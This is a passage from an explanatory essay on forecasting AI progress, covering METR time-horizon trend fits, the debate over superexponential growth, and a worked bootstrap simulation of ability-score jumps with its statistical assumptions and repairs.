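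That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The S-curve is fitted by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves. Missing GPT-2's horizon by a factor of ten is then an error of 18 seconds, while missing o3's by a tenth is an error of 11 minutes, which counts over a thousand times as much once squared. The last few models therefore determine almost all of the S-curve's shape, and the exponential does worse on a measure it was never fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the same data used to fit it.

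METR's estimates for later models are above the ceiling implied by the S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. If the horizon was around two hours at the June 2025 inflection point, which is roughly o3's horizon, the ceiling is around four hours. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the data, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

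The original exponential did better. Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days, it gives about 5 hours for February 2026. Both curves were too low because growth had sped up.

### Several S-curves can look like one exponential

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points of November 2024 for the base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

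The two S-curves together can look like steady exponential growth, because reasoning takes off as the base models level off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. While all of them are growing, their growth rates add up. As each one levels off, the overall rate falls a little, and after the last inflection point their product stays nearly flat.

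On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming that researchers will keep making breakthroughs as large as reasoning. That may be a good assumption, since they have made several in the past decade, but fitting a curve can't establish it. Ge and colleagues leave the question open and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Like the exponential, it was therefore too low for early 2026, but the plateau it predicts has hardly had time to appear. METR may not be able to tell whether it appears, because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was already "at least 16 hours".

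Time horizon measurements are less reliable for stronger models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates depend more on analysis choices as models solve most of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed older ones less, which by itself makes the trend a little flatter. This change is far too small to support a ceiling of four hours, but it could matter when testing for a slight bend in the trend.

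Even the earlier estimates relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing sweeping conclusions from 14 samples. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60 percent of the tasks that take one to two hours but received a horizon of only 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

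### Is growth faster than exponential?

Other forecasters think that progress will be faster than exponential. Growth is *superexponential* if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, includes this possibility in its forecasting model through a parameter $d$. At $d = 1$ every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard, and at $d = 0.92$ each one is 8 percent easier than the last.

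Suppose, as a simplification, that an easier doubling takes proportionally less time and that the first takes four months. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$4 \times \frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d} \text{ months}$$

With $d = 0.92$, five doublings take 17 months, compared with 20 months for an exponential. Three months is about the gap between two model releases, so a forecaster could easily miss the difference. But as $n$ grows, the total time approaches 4/0.08 = 50 months, and at that point the horizon becomes infinite, while an exponential remains finite at every date.

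Small changes in $d$ therefore have large effects. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing $d$ from 0.92 to 1 in the AI Futures model moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a more aggressive group of settings, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR (2026) grants that there is a good argument for superexponential growth eventually, but warns that forecasters have little data on how strong it will be.

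In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit more than about 5 percent weight based on the measurements then available. He accepted that horizons had grown faster in the latest year than over the previous five, and he expected superexponential growth at some point, once AI speeds up AI research. But he objected to treating the recent acceleration as a sign that growth would keep accelerating.

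His main reason was that reasoning models offered a simpler explanation. Companies had only just started training them with large amounts of computing power, so they could increase that amount very quickly from a low starting point. Once this training costs about as much as the older kind, spending on it can't keep growing faster than the rest of the budget, and the trend should fall back towards its earlier pace. A new technique might cause another burst, but the shape of the current one doesn't show how often such techniques appear.

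Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. A model that works on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to train. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too.

He recommended fitting an exponential to a period as long as the forecast, so a forecast one year ahead would use the last year of data and one five years ahead would use the last five. This has worked fairly well so far. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. Redwood Research found a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, which would put the horizon at about 9 hours in February 2026, reasonably close to Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

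One AI Futures author replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He said the measurements gave little reason to prefer either curve, and that the model's superexponential option rested on a conceptual argument that later doublings should be easier. He argued that going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning and consistently correcting one's own errors, while someone who can already make steady progress for a million years needs almost no new skills to continue for ten million.

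Hilton doubted that such general skills exist, because a ten-million-year project might well be harder than ten separate million-year projects, since somebody has to combine the results. He compared the argument to expecting chess programs to improve faster and faster once they have mastered tactics, which hasn't happened. The AI Futures author thought the comparison unfair, because the best chess programs are already far better than people, while his own argument was about reaching the level of the best people.

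*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* gives a more modest form of the argument, in which an AI that can do weeks of real work could probably do years of it with slight modifications. This seems plausible to me and doesn't require intuitions about million-year projects, but it still doesn't give a value for $d$.

Both sides agreed that the data settle little, and a later reanalysis supports them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results, including the difficulty of individual tasks. The shapes scored almost equally well on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. These are the average dates at which they reach a horizon of one month of work, and one of 125 years, a threshold from the debate over when AI could take over coding:

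| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (horizon grows exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing curves reach the first threshold within ten months of each other, but their dates for the second are spread over about two and a half years. A METR researcher objected that the analysis had left out models from before 2024, and suspected that the more sharply curved shapes would fit those models badly. The analyst added the earlier models and found that the four shapes still scored about equally well, though none of them fit a visible kink in the trend well.

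By the autumn of 2026, AI's progress in mathematics had made Hilton less sure of his position. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had noticed that the problems AI could solve took people about ten times longer each year: five seconds, then a minute, ten minutes, and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown expected from this trend that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in perhaps 2028, but by his account it happened much sooner.

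Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his argument. The study would be hard to do, because calculating a 50 percent time horizon requires knowing how many problems AI attempts as well as how many it solves, and people hear about the famous problems it solves but not about all the ones it attempts.

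## Simulating progress from observed score jumps

As Khoja and Hiscott point out, current models stop learning once their training ends, so the best score on the ten abilities stays the same until a company releases a better model. The score then jumps, whereas the lines and curves so far rise a little every day. Instead of fitting a curve, a forecaster can measure the past jumps and assume that future ones will be similar in size.

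This matters most when one jump is unusually large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that the faster growth of METR's time horizons in 2025 was consistent with a "one-time bump" when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the old average. If so, anyone who fits a trendline to 2025 alone is treating a single jump as a lasting increase in pace. In a simulation built from observed jumps, one that large may or may not happen again.

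Greenblatt expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives a time horizon of about 7.5 hours for February 2026, well below Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. This doesn't look like a return to the old pace, though one model isn't much evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily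 check answers and train models on the results.

Only two systems, GPT-4 and GPT-5, have been scored on the ten abilities, so nobody can tell a one-time gain from a faster pace of progress. A forecaster who simulates jumps has to assume that the jumps between these two systems are typical, including any that came from a one-time breakthrough.

### The algorithm

The simulation uses *resampling*, also called bootstrapping, which means drawing at random from observed values and putting the value back after each draw. The values here are the ten jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They are called *pooled jumps* when the jump for any ability can be drawn from all ten. Each round of draws is a *step*, which represents the time between two scored systems.

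1. List the observed jumps: 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7.
2. Give each ability its GPT-5 score and set the clock to August 2025.
3. For each ability, draw one jump from the list.
4. Add the jump to the ability's score, but stop at 10.
5. Move the clock forward by one step, here 2.4 years.
6. Add up the ten scores. If the total is below 95, go back to number 3. Otherwise, write down the date.
7. Start again from number 2. After several thousand simulated histories, report the spread of the dates.

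In symbols, ability $i$ has the score $s_{i,t}$ after $t$ steps, and

$$s_{i,t+1} = \min(10,\; s_{i,t} + J_{i,t})$$

where $J_{i,t}$ is a fresh draw from the list.

No one seems to have published a forecast that samples jumps in these scores, so what follows is a constructed example.

Suppose that in the first step of one simulated history, the draws are 7 for vision, 6 for working memory, 4 each for hearing and knowledge, 2 for reasoning, 1 for memory retrieval, and 0 each for speed and memory storage. Vision would go from 4 to 11, but it is capped at 10. Reading and writing is already at the maximum, as is mathematics, so their draws don't matter. The total is now 77.

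In the second step, the draws are 6 for storage, 4 for retrieval, 2 for speed and 0 for reasoning, which brings the total to 89. In the third, they are 4 for storage, 0 for retrieval, 6 for speed and 1 for reasoning. The total reaches 99, so this history crosses 95 in October 2032.

Simulating more histories makes the answer vary less from one run of the program to the next. With 1,000 histories, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 the standard error falls to 0.5 points. This example is small enough to count every combination of draws, so the percentages below contain only rounding error.

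### Why the simulation is slower than the line

The ten jumps add up to 30, so the average draw is 3 points. Drawing one jump for each of the ten abilities therefore gives an average total of 30 points per step, the same as the straight line gains in 2.4 years. But many of those points are lost because they would push an ability past its maximum score.

Reasoning, for example, starts at 7 and has room for 3 more points. Of the ten possible draws, three add nothing, one adds 1 point, one adds 2, and the other five (4, 4, 6, 6 and 7) can each add only 3. The expected gain is

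$$\frac{3\times 0 + 1 + 2 + 5\times 3}{10} = 1.8$$

so reasoning has an expected score of 8.8 after one step. The same calculation for the other abilities, and for sums of two or three draws, gives these expected scores:

| Ability | GPT-5 | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
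| Reasoning | 7 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 4 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Vision | 4 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Hearing | 6 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Speed | 3 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | **57** | **76.5** | **88.0** | **94.1** |

In the first step, a total of 6 points drawn for reading and writing and for mathematics can't be added to their scores, and jumps in other abilities exceed their ceilings by another 4.5, so the total rises by 19.5 points. It rises by only 11.5 in the second step and about 6 in the third, because more and more abilities have reached their ceilings. The line through the totals, which reaches 95 in August 2028, keeps rising as if points above the ceilings still counted.

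### How memory storage holds up the total

The total can't reach 95 until storage has at least 5 points. Storage starts at 0, and only three of the ten possible draws (6, 6 and 7) are large enough to get it there in one step. So after one step, storage alone keeps the total below 95 in 70 percent of the histories.

There are 100 equally likely pairs of draws over two steps, and the blocked ones are those that add up to 4 or less:

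- If the first draw is one of the three zeros, seven second draws (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4) leave storage short, which makes 21 pairs.
- If it is the 1, five second draws do so (0, 0, 0, 1 and 2), which makes 5 pairs.
- If it is the 2, the same five draws leave storage short, for another 5.
- If it is one of the two 4s, only the three zeros do, for 6.

That makes 37 blocked pairs, or 37 percent. The same method works for three steps. After a 0, the next two draws must add up to 4 or less, which 37 pairs do. After a 1 they must add up to 3 or less (24 pairs), after a 2 to 2 or less (22 pairs), and after a 4 to exactly 0 (9 pairs). The count is

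$$3\times 37 + 24 + 22 + 2\times 9 = 175$$

out of 1,000, or 17.5 percent.

Ge and colleagues argue that forecasting AI comes down to whether to expect another breakthrough as large as the one in reasoning, which gained 7 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For storage, the simulation draws each step's gain from ten past jumps, three of which were 6 or 7 points. The forecaster has therefore in effect assumed a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough in memory every 2.4 years, without choosing that probability.

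### The expected total and the median date

Storage isn't the only ability that can fall short, so fewer histories reach 95 than the figures for storage suggest:

| Steps | Date | Expected total | Storage below 5 | Total has reached 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2028 | 76.5 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | May 2030 | 88.0 | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | October 2032 | 94.1 | 17.5% | 52% |
| 4 | March 2035 | 97.3 | 8% | 81% |
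| 5 | August 2037 | 98.8 | 3% | 94% |

At least half the histories have crossed 95 by the third step, but not by the second, so the median crossing date is October 2032. The expected total doesn't pass 95 until the fourth step.

The two differ because a simulated total can't go above 100 but can stay far below 95. If three histories have totals of 99, 96 and 81, two of them have crossed 95, but their average is 92. Estimating the median by the date when the average total reaches 95 therefore gives too late a date here. The average crossing date is different again, at about 3.6 steps, or the spring of 2034, because a few histories go a very long time without a decent jump in storage.

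The median date is sensitive to small changes in the threshold and to chance. Khoja's forecast was for a score *above* 95, which in whole points means at least 96. Only 44 percent of the simulated histories have reached 96 after three steps, so the median moves to the fourth step, in March 2035. Raising the threshold by one point delays the median by 2.4 years because the simulated scores can change only at the end of a step. Even with the threshold at 95, a simulation of only 1,000 histories would give the later date about one time in seven by chance.

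The whole spread is more informative. About 80 percent of the histories cross in the second, third or fourth step, between May 2030 and March 2035.

### How long a step should be

All of these dates depend on the length of a step. The draws are the same whatever the length, so a forecaster can change the clock without rerunning anything:

| Length of a step | Third step (52% have crossed) | Fourth step (81% have crossed) |
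|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | October 2032 | March 2035 |
| 1.5 years | February 2030 | August 2031 |
| 1 year | August 2028 | August 2029 |

The jumps in the list took 2.4 years, so drawing from them once a year, as someone who expects a major new model every year might do, makes progress 2.4 times as fast as it was between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The median then falls in August 2028, the same month as the straight line's crossing date. This is a coincidence, because the faster pace happens to make up for the points lost at the ceilings.

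More frequent releases don't by themselves justify a shorter step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that many more notable models, such as GPT-4o and o3, came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and suggests this as a reason why people's sense of the two gaps didn't match its estimates. If someone had graded the models in between, the steps would be shorter, but there would be more of them covering the same 30 points. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI similarly interpolated between record scores in one version of its data, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

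More steps would also make the simulated histories more alike. If each of the ten jumps had come in two equal halves, 1.2 years apart, and the simulation drew the halves separately, the average pace would be the same. But storage would block 79 percent of the histories after 2.4 years instead of 70 percent, 32 percent after 4.8 years instead of 37, and 9 percent after 7.2 years instead of 17.5. With more draws in the same period, good and bad luck average out sooner, so storage starts working very early or very late in fewer histories. Grading GPT-4o would therefore narrow the forecast even if its score were exactly as expected.

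A real change of pace, however, is a good reason to shorten the step. Suppose progress became 2.5 times as fast when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5 came out eleven months later, so the jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 already include part of the speed-up. The average pace over that period was about 1.6 times the old pace, and the new pace is about 1.6 times that average. Jumps of the same size would then take about 1.5 years, which puts the median in February 2030. This assumes that the speed-up in programming and mathematics also applies to vision and memory, which is doubtful.

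Khoja's forecast, 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030, implies steps shorter than 2.4 years. With 2.4-year steps, the simulation gives 0.1 percent and 13 percent for those dates. With one-year steps, it gives 52 percent and 94 percent, which is close to his first figure but gives a long delay less probability than he does. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage, so it makes sense that his forecast is much earlier than one in which the jump drawn for vision or hearing can be zero three times out of ten.

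### Pooled jumps or each ability's own

Pooling the jumps lets storage improve even though it never has. The simulation could instead sample each ability's jumps only from that ability's own past. With two scored systems, each ability has exactly one past jump, so all 10,000 simulated histories would be identical. Reasoning always gains 7, working memory 2, and storage 0. The total rises to 71, then 75, then 77, and stays there, as it did with the ten capped lines.

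So all the randomness in the worked example comes from pooling, and without it no simulated history would reach 95. The forecaster assumes that an ability's own record doesn't help predict its next jump. Vision, which has just gained 4 points, therefore has the same chance of each possible jump as storage, which has gained none.

This has some merit, since three of the four abilities on which GPT-4 scored 0 had improved a lot by GPT-5. But the fourth, storage, was still at 0.

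Better evidence for borrowing from other records comes from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each a game with a particular set of rules, and tried to predict how much each new record would improve on the last. They used one model that estimated each category's trend separately. For another, they assumed that the trends resemble one another, so the model pulled a category's estimate towards the average when there was little data.

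With only three records per category, the model that shared information had an average error of 3.29 percent, compared with 3.54 percent for the separate trends. Predicting no improvement did about as badly as the separate trends, at 3.55 percent. With thirty records per category, the separate trends did slightly better (1.25 percent compared with 1.27). The ten abilities have one jump each, so on this evidence a forecaster should rely heavily on data from the other abilities. But games resemble each other more than memory resembles mathematics, and even for games, the better model still used each category's own records, which full pooling ignores.

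### The nearest published methods

Erdil and Sevilla also simulated future records, using what seems to be the published method closest to jump sampling. They drew the size of each improvement over the previous record from the category's fitted trend, in which improvements get smaller as records accumulate. They fitted a second trend to the waiting times between records. If the waits were getting longer, they drew new waits from that trend. Otherwise, they resampled the observed waits.

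They then forecast the record eight weeks ahead, with an average error of 3.17 percent, compared with 3.99 percent for assuming that the record wouldn't change. The improvement is modest but statistically very clear, because they made the comparison for many records in all 25 categories.

The jump simulation for the ten abilities could resample its waiting times in the same way, but there is only one to resample, so every draw would be 2.4 years. The worked example therefore uses a fixed step length. This makes the spread of dates too narrow, because releases aren't evenly spaced.

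Erdil and Sevilla applied a similar model to 254 AI benchmarks with at least four record scores each. They hid the last improvement on each benchmark and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The average error was 16.9 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for predicting no improvement. They didn't forecast when improvements would happen, and none of the benchmarks had more than 14 record scores. Predictions for single improvements were also very imprecise, with the top of the 95 percent range for the next improvement roughly 54 times the bottom.

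The more recent *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast milestones in AI capabilities from dated events, such as releases and test results, but ended up auditing the evidence and didn't forecast a date. Few records connected a system's abilities to the resources behind it, different versions of a benchmark didn't always use the same scale, and many of the results came from a small number of sources. If a false jump caused by a change of test version got into the list of observed jumps, a simulation could draw it repeatedly as if it were real progress.

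### Simulations that draw a trend instead

AI forecasters often run thousands of simulations, but they usually sample something other than score jumps. The best-known example is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*. It estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

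Their simpler model extends METR's trend in time horizons. Each simulated future begins with a set of draws that describe the trend:

- **Doubling time.** The starting value has a median of about 4.5 months, with an 80 percent range from 2.5 to 9.
- **Time horizon needed.** Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was ten years of work, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was only a month and a half.
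- **Shape of growth.** Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45 percent that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent that each takes 10 percent more.

The simulation also draws values for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and for how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Each simulated future then follows its own smooth path to a date. In April 2025, both forecasters' medians were in 2027. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033.

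A simulation produces a much wider spread of outcomes if it draws one doubling time and keeps it than if it draws a new one at every step. Suppose a simulated future requires ten doublings, and the 80 percent range for the doubling time is 2.5 to 9 months. With a single draw, the range for all ten doublings is 25 to 90 months. With a new draw from the same distribution for each doubling, fast and slow ones partly cancel, and the range narrows to about 43 to 66 months.

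Whether to draw once or afresh depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Drawing once captures uncertainty about the true pace of progress, since a forecaster who guesses the pace too high will be too high every year. If the uncertainty is about the luck of individual releases, drawing afresh is more suitable. Jump sampling includes only this luck, because it assumes the ten observed jumps perfectly describe what can happen.

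Jump sampling takes all of its numbers from the score history, except the length of a step. Lifland and Jurkovic also looked at METR's data, but many of their ranges are personal estimates. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and argue that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. In May 2025, Lifland changed several parts of the model in response to criticism, and the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, accounted for about 13 months. He measured each change with 5,000 simulated futures, which he considered accurate to within a month or two, so the number of runs was a much smaller source of error than the design of the model.

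The other model in the forecast is closer to jump sampling. It starts when AI masters a particular set of research tasks and lists the gaps that still separate it from a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. The simulation draws the number of months needed to cross each gap and adds them up. Lifland estimated that crossing the gap for working without feedback would take 6 months, with an 80 percent range from under 1 month to 45. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 18 months.

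Jump sampling draws a random amount of progress for a fixed period, whereas this model draws the time needed for a fixed amount of progress. To apply this model to the ten abilities, a forecaster would have to estimate how long memory storage is likely to take. That estimate would be difficult and mostly opinion, but it would be specific to memory. The jump simulation instead bases the chances of progress in storage on how much GPT-5 improved at mathematics, hearing and all the other abilities.

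## What jump simulation assumes and how it can be repaired

The simulation's median date of October 2032 depends on several assumptions, including pooling. Each has a remedy, but most remedies need a number that can't be estimated from two scored systems, so the forecaster has to take it from other data or use judgement.

### Ten jumps from one release

All ten jumps come from the same model change. If OpenAI had spent much less on training GPT-5, most of them would probably have been smaller, and a more generous grader might have raised several at once. The ten jumps therefore contain less information about the pace of progress than jumps from ten different releases would.

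A standard formula shows how much less. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. If every pair of jumps has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ jumps show the average about as precisely as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten jumps count as 1.8.

The margin of error grows even more than this suggests, because part of the variation can't be seen in a single release. If a large budget adds 2 points to every jump, the differences between the jumps stay the same. The variance of the ten jumps, 7.6, measures only those differences. At a correlation of 0.5, that is half of the total variance, and the other half, also 7.6, is common to all ten jumps. With both halves included, the standard error of the average gain per release is 29 points on the total score, almost as large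 as the observed gain of 30. If the jumps were independent, it would be 8.7.

The usual remedy is to resample whole releases. The forecaster puts each release's ten jumps in one row of a table, draws one row per step, and applies it to all ten abilities, so abilities that improved together in the past also do so in the simulation. With five past releases, three steps can produce 35 different combinations, ignoring order. With only one past release, every simulated history ends at the same total, 77, as it does when each ability draws only from its own past.

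A smaller repair uses only the existing data. At the start of each simulated history, the forecaster draws a new list of ten jumps from the original ten, with replacement, and uses that list throughout. One history's list might contain one zero and another's six, which reflects some of the uncertainty about the list itself. With this change, Storage still has fewer than 5 points after three steps in 21 percent of the histories, up from 17.5 percent. But this method also treats the ten jumps as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

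The same problem comes up, in a milder form, whenever a dataset contains near-copies of a model. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied a leaderboard that lists some models several times with different reasoning settings. Resampling 89 distinct models instead of all 96 entries hardly changed one of the main results, on how well some benchmarks predict others. But counting each model only once raised the estimated effect of release dates on the agreement between benchmarks from 14.9 to 24.1 percentage points.

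### Abilities that improve together

The simulation draws each ability's jump separately, so a large jump in vision doesn't make a large jump in hearing more likely. Suppose there are only two abilities, and each gains either 0 or 6 points per step with equal probability. With separate draws, the total gains 0 points a quarter of the time, 6 points half the time and 12 points a quarter of the time. If the two abilities always move together, the total gains 0 points half the time and 12 points half the time. The average gain is 6 points in both cases, but gains of 0 and 12 are twice as likely when the abilities move together.

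For $n$ abilities whose jumps have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total gain is

$$n\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Ignoring ceilings, if each ability's jump is drawn independently from the ten in the list, the standard deviation of the total gain in one step is 8 points. It rises to 22 points if the draws have a correlation of 0.7, and to 26 if all ten abilities move together.

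Moving together also brings the crossing date forward. In the most extreme version, each step has a single draw, which every ability adds to its score. A draw of 6 or 7 then takes GPT-5's total to at least 95 in one step. The shares of histories that have reached 95 are:

| Date | Separate draws | One draw for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0.1% | 30% |
| May 2030 | 13% | 59% |
| October 2032 | 52% | 79% |
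| March 2035 | 81% | 90% |

When all ten abilities share a draw instead of drawing separately, the median moves from October 2032 to May 2030, although the average draw is still 3 points. A total of 95 leaves room for only 5 missing points across all ten abilities. At least one ability usually lags behind with separate draws, whereas a shared draw lets the weak abilities catch up at the same time.

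The truth is presumably in between. A forecaster who wants a correlation of 0.7 can use one shared draw in 70 percent of the steps and separate draws in the rest. About 21 percent of the histories then reach 95 in the first step. A smoother method, called a Gaussian copula, gives each ability a random number

$$z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $Z$ is the same for all ten abilities and $\varepsilon_i$ is separate for each. Both come from a bell curve. The forecaster converts $z_i$ to a percentile and takes the jump at that percentile of the sorted list. An ability still has the same chance of each jump as before, but high jumps tend to come together.

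### How strongly scores correlate

The forecaster can't measure $\rho$ from one pair of models, so they have to look at other benchmarks. Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73, with correlations nearly as high across categories of benchmarks as within them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two earlier studies with averages of 0.56 and 0.73. In the factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

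These figures are too high for the simulation because they measure how scores correlate across models, while the simulation needs the correlation between jumps. Any two scores that rise over time will correlate. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2019 at nearly everything, so a list containing both shows a strong correlation even if progress in one ability doesn't improve another. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason.

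Removing the common trend gives a better estimate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a line through time for each of five benchmarks and correlated the residuals, which lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu's adjustment for release date lowered the leading factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

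The correlation may also be falling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found an average correlation between four benchmarks of 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 for models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release reasoning models. But the second figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a decline.

A correlation between 0.4 and 0.7 seems a reasonable assumption for abilities that ordinary benchmarks cover. It is harder to defend for memory storage, where the score stayed at 0 while reasoning gained 7 points.

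It also matters why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

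One piece of evidence favours the contingent world. After the general factor, the largest pattern in Epoch AI's data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models do better than expected at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefits apparently didn't carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that the pattern is only borderline significant.

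In a deep world, a breakthrough in reasoning should also help storage, so it makes sense for all ten abilities to share a draw. In a contingent world, the shared draw mostly represents money and computing power. Storage would benefit only if companies spent some of that money on it, and a fall in investment would slow progress on all ten abilities.

### Jumps larger than any in the list

Resampling can only return observed jumps. The largest jump in the list is 7, so no ability can gain 8 points in a simulated step. None can gain 3 or 5 either, because the list happens not to include those values.

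The limit of 7 is too strict because it prevents any simulated jump from being larger than the largest of the ten past ones. If a future jump comes from the same source as those ten, and we ignore ties, each of the eleven jumps is equally likely to be the largest, so the future one has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a record. A step contains ten new jumps, and by the same reasoning the chance that at least one of them beats all ten old ones is one half.

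This is less serious than it sounds because each ability's score is capped at 10. Only storage is more than 7 points below that cap, so it is the only ability for which allowing a jump of more than 7 points could make a difference.

One remedy is *smoothed resampling*, in which the forecaster adds a little random noise to each value drawn. For example, every jump other than zero could change by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. Zeros stay unchanged to avoid adding progress where there was none. This fills the gaps at 3 and 5 and allows a jump of 8. Storage then has fewer than 5 points in 63 percent of the histories after one step, compared with 70 percent without the noise, but the difference almost disappears by the third step. The forecaster chooses how much noise to add, and can sensibly base it on how much graders disagree.

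Smoothing doesn't help much with the possibility of a jump far larger than any so far. For that, the forecaster can replace the list with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. In a Pareto distribution, the standard example, the chance of exceeding $x$ is

$$P(J > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for values above a minimum $m$. With $\alpha = 2$, doubling the size of a jump makes it only four times rarer. Under a bell curve, it could easily become thousands of times rarer. Ten jumps contain almost no information about $\alpha$, because it describes events that happen less often than one time in ten.

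When scores run from 0 to 10, a cruder method does nearly as well. The forecaster can add an eleventh jump of 10 points to the list, so that a record jump has the 1 in 11 chance it should have. The share of simulated histories in which storage has fewer than 5 points then falls from 70 to 64 percent after one step and from 17.5 to 13 percent after three. Part of this improvement comes simply from raising the average jump from 3 to 3.6 points.

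Heavy tails matter much more for a measure without a ceiling. Epoch AI points out that its Capabilities Index, like a chess rating, has no maximum score to limit an exceptional jump.

### Partial pooling

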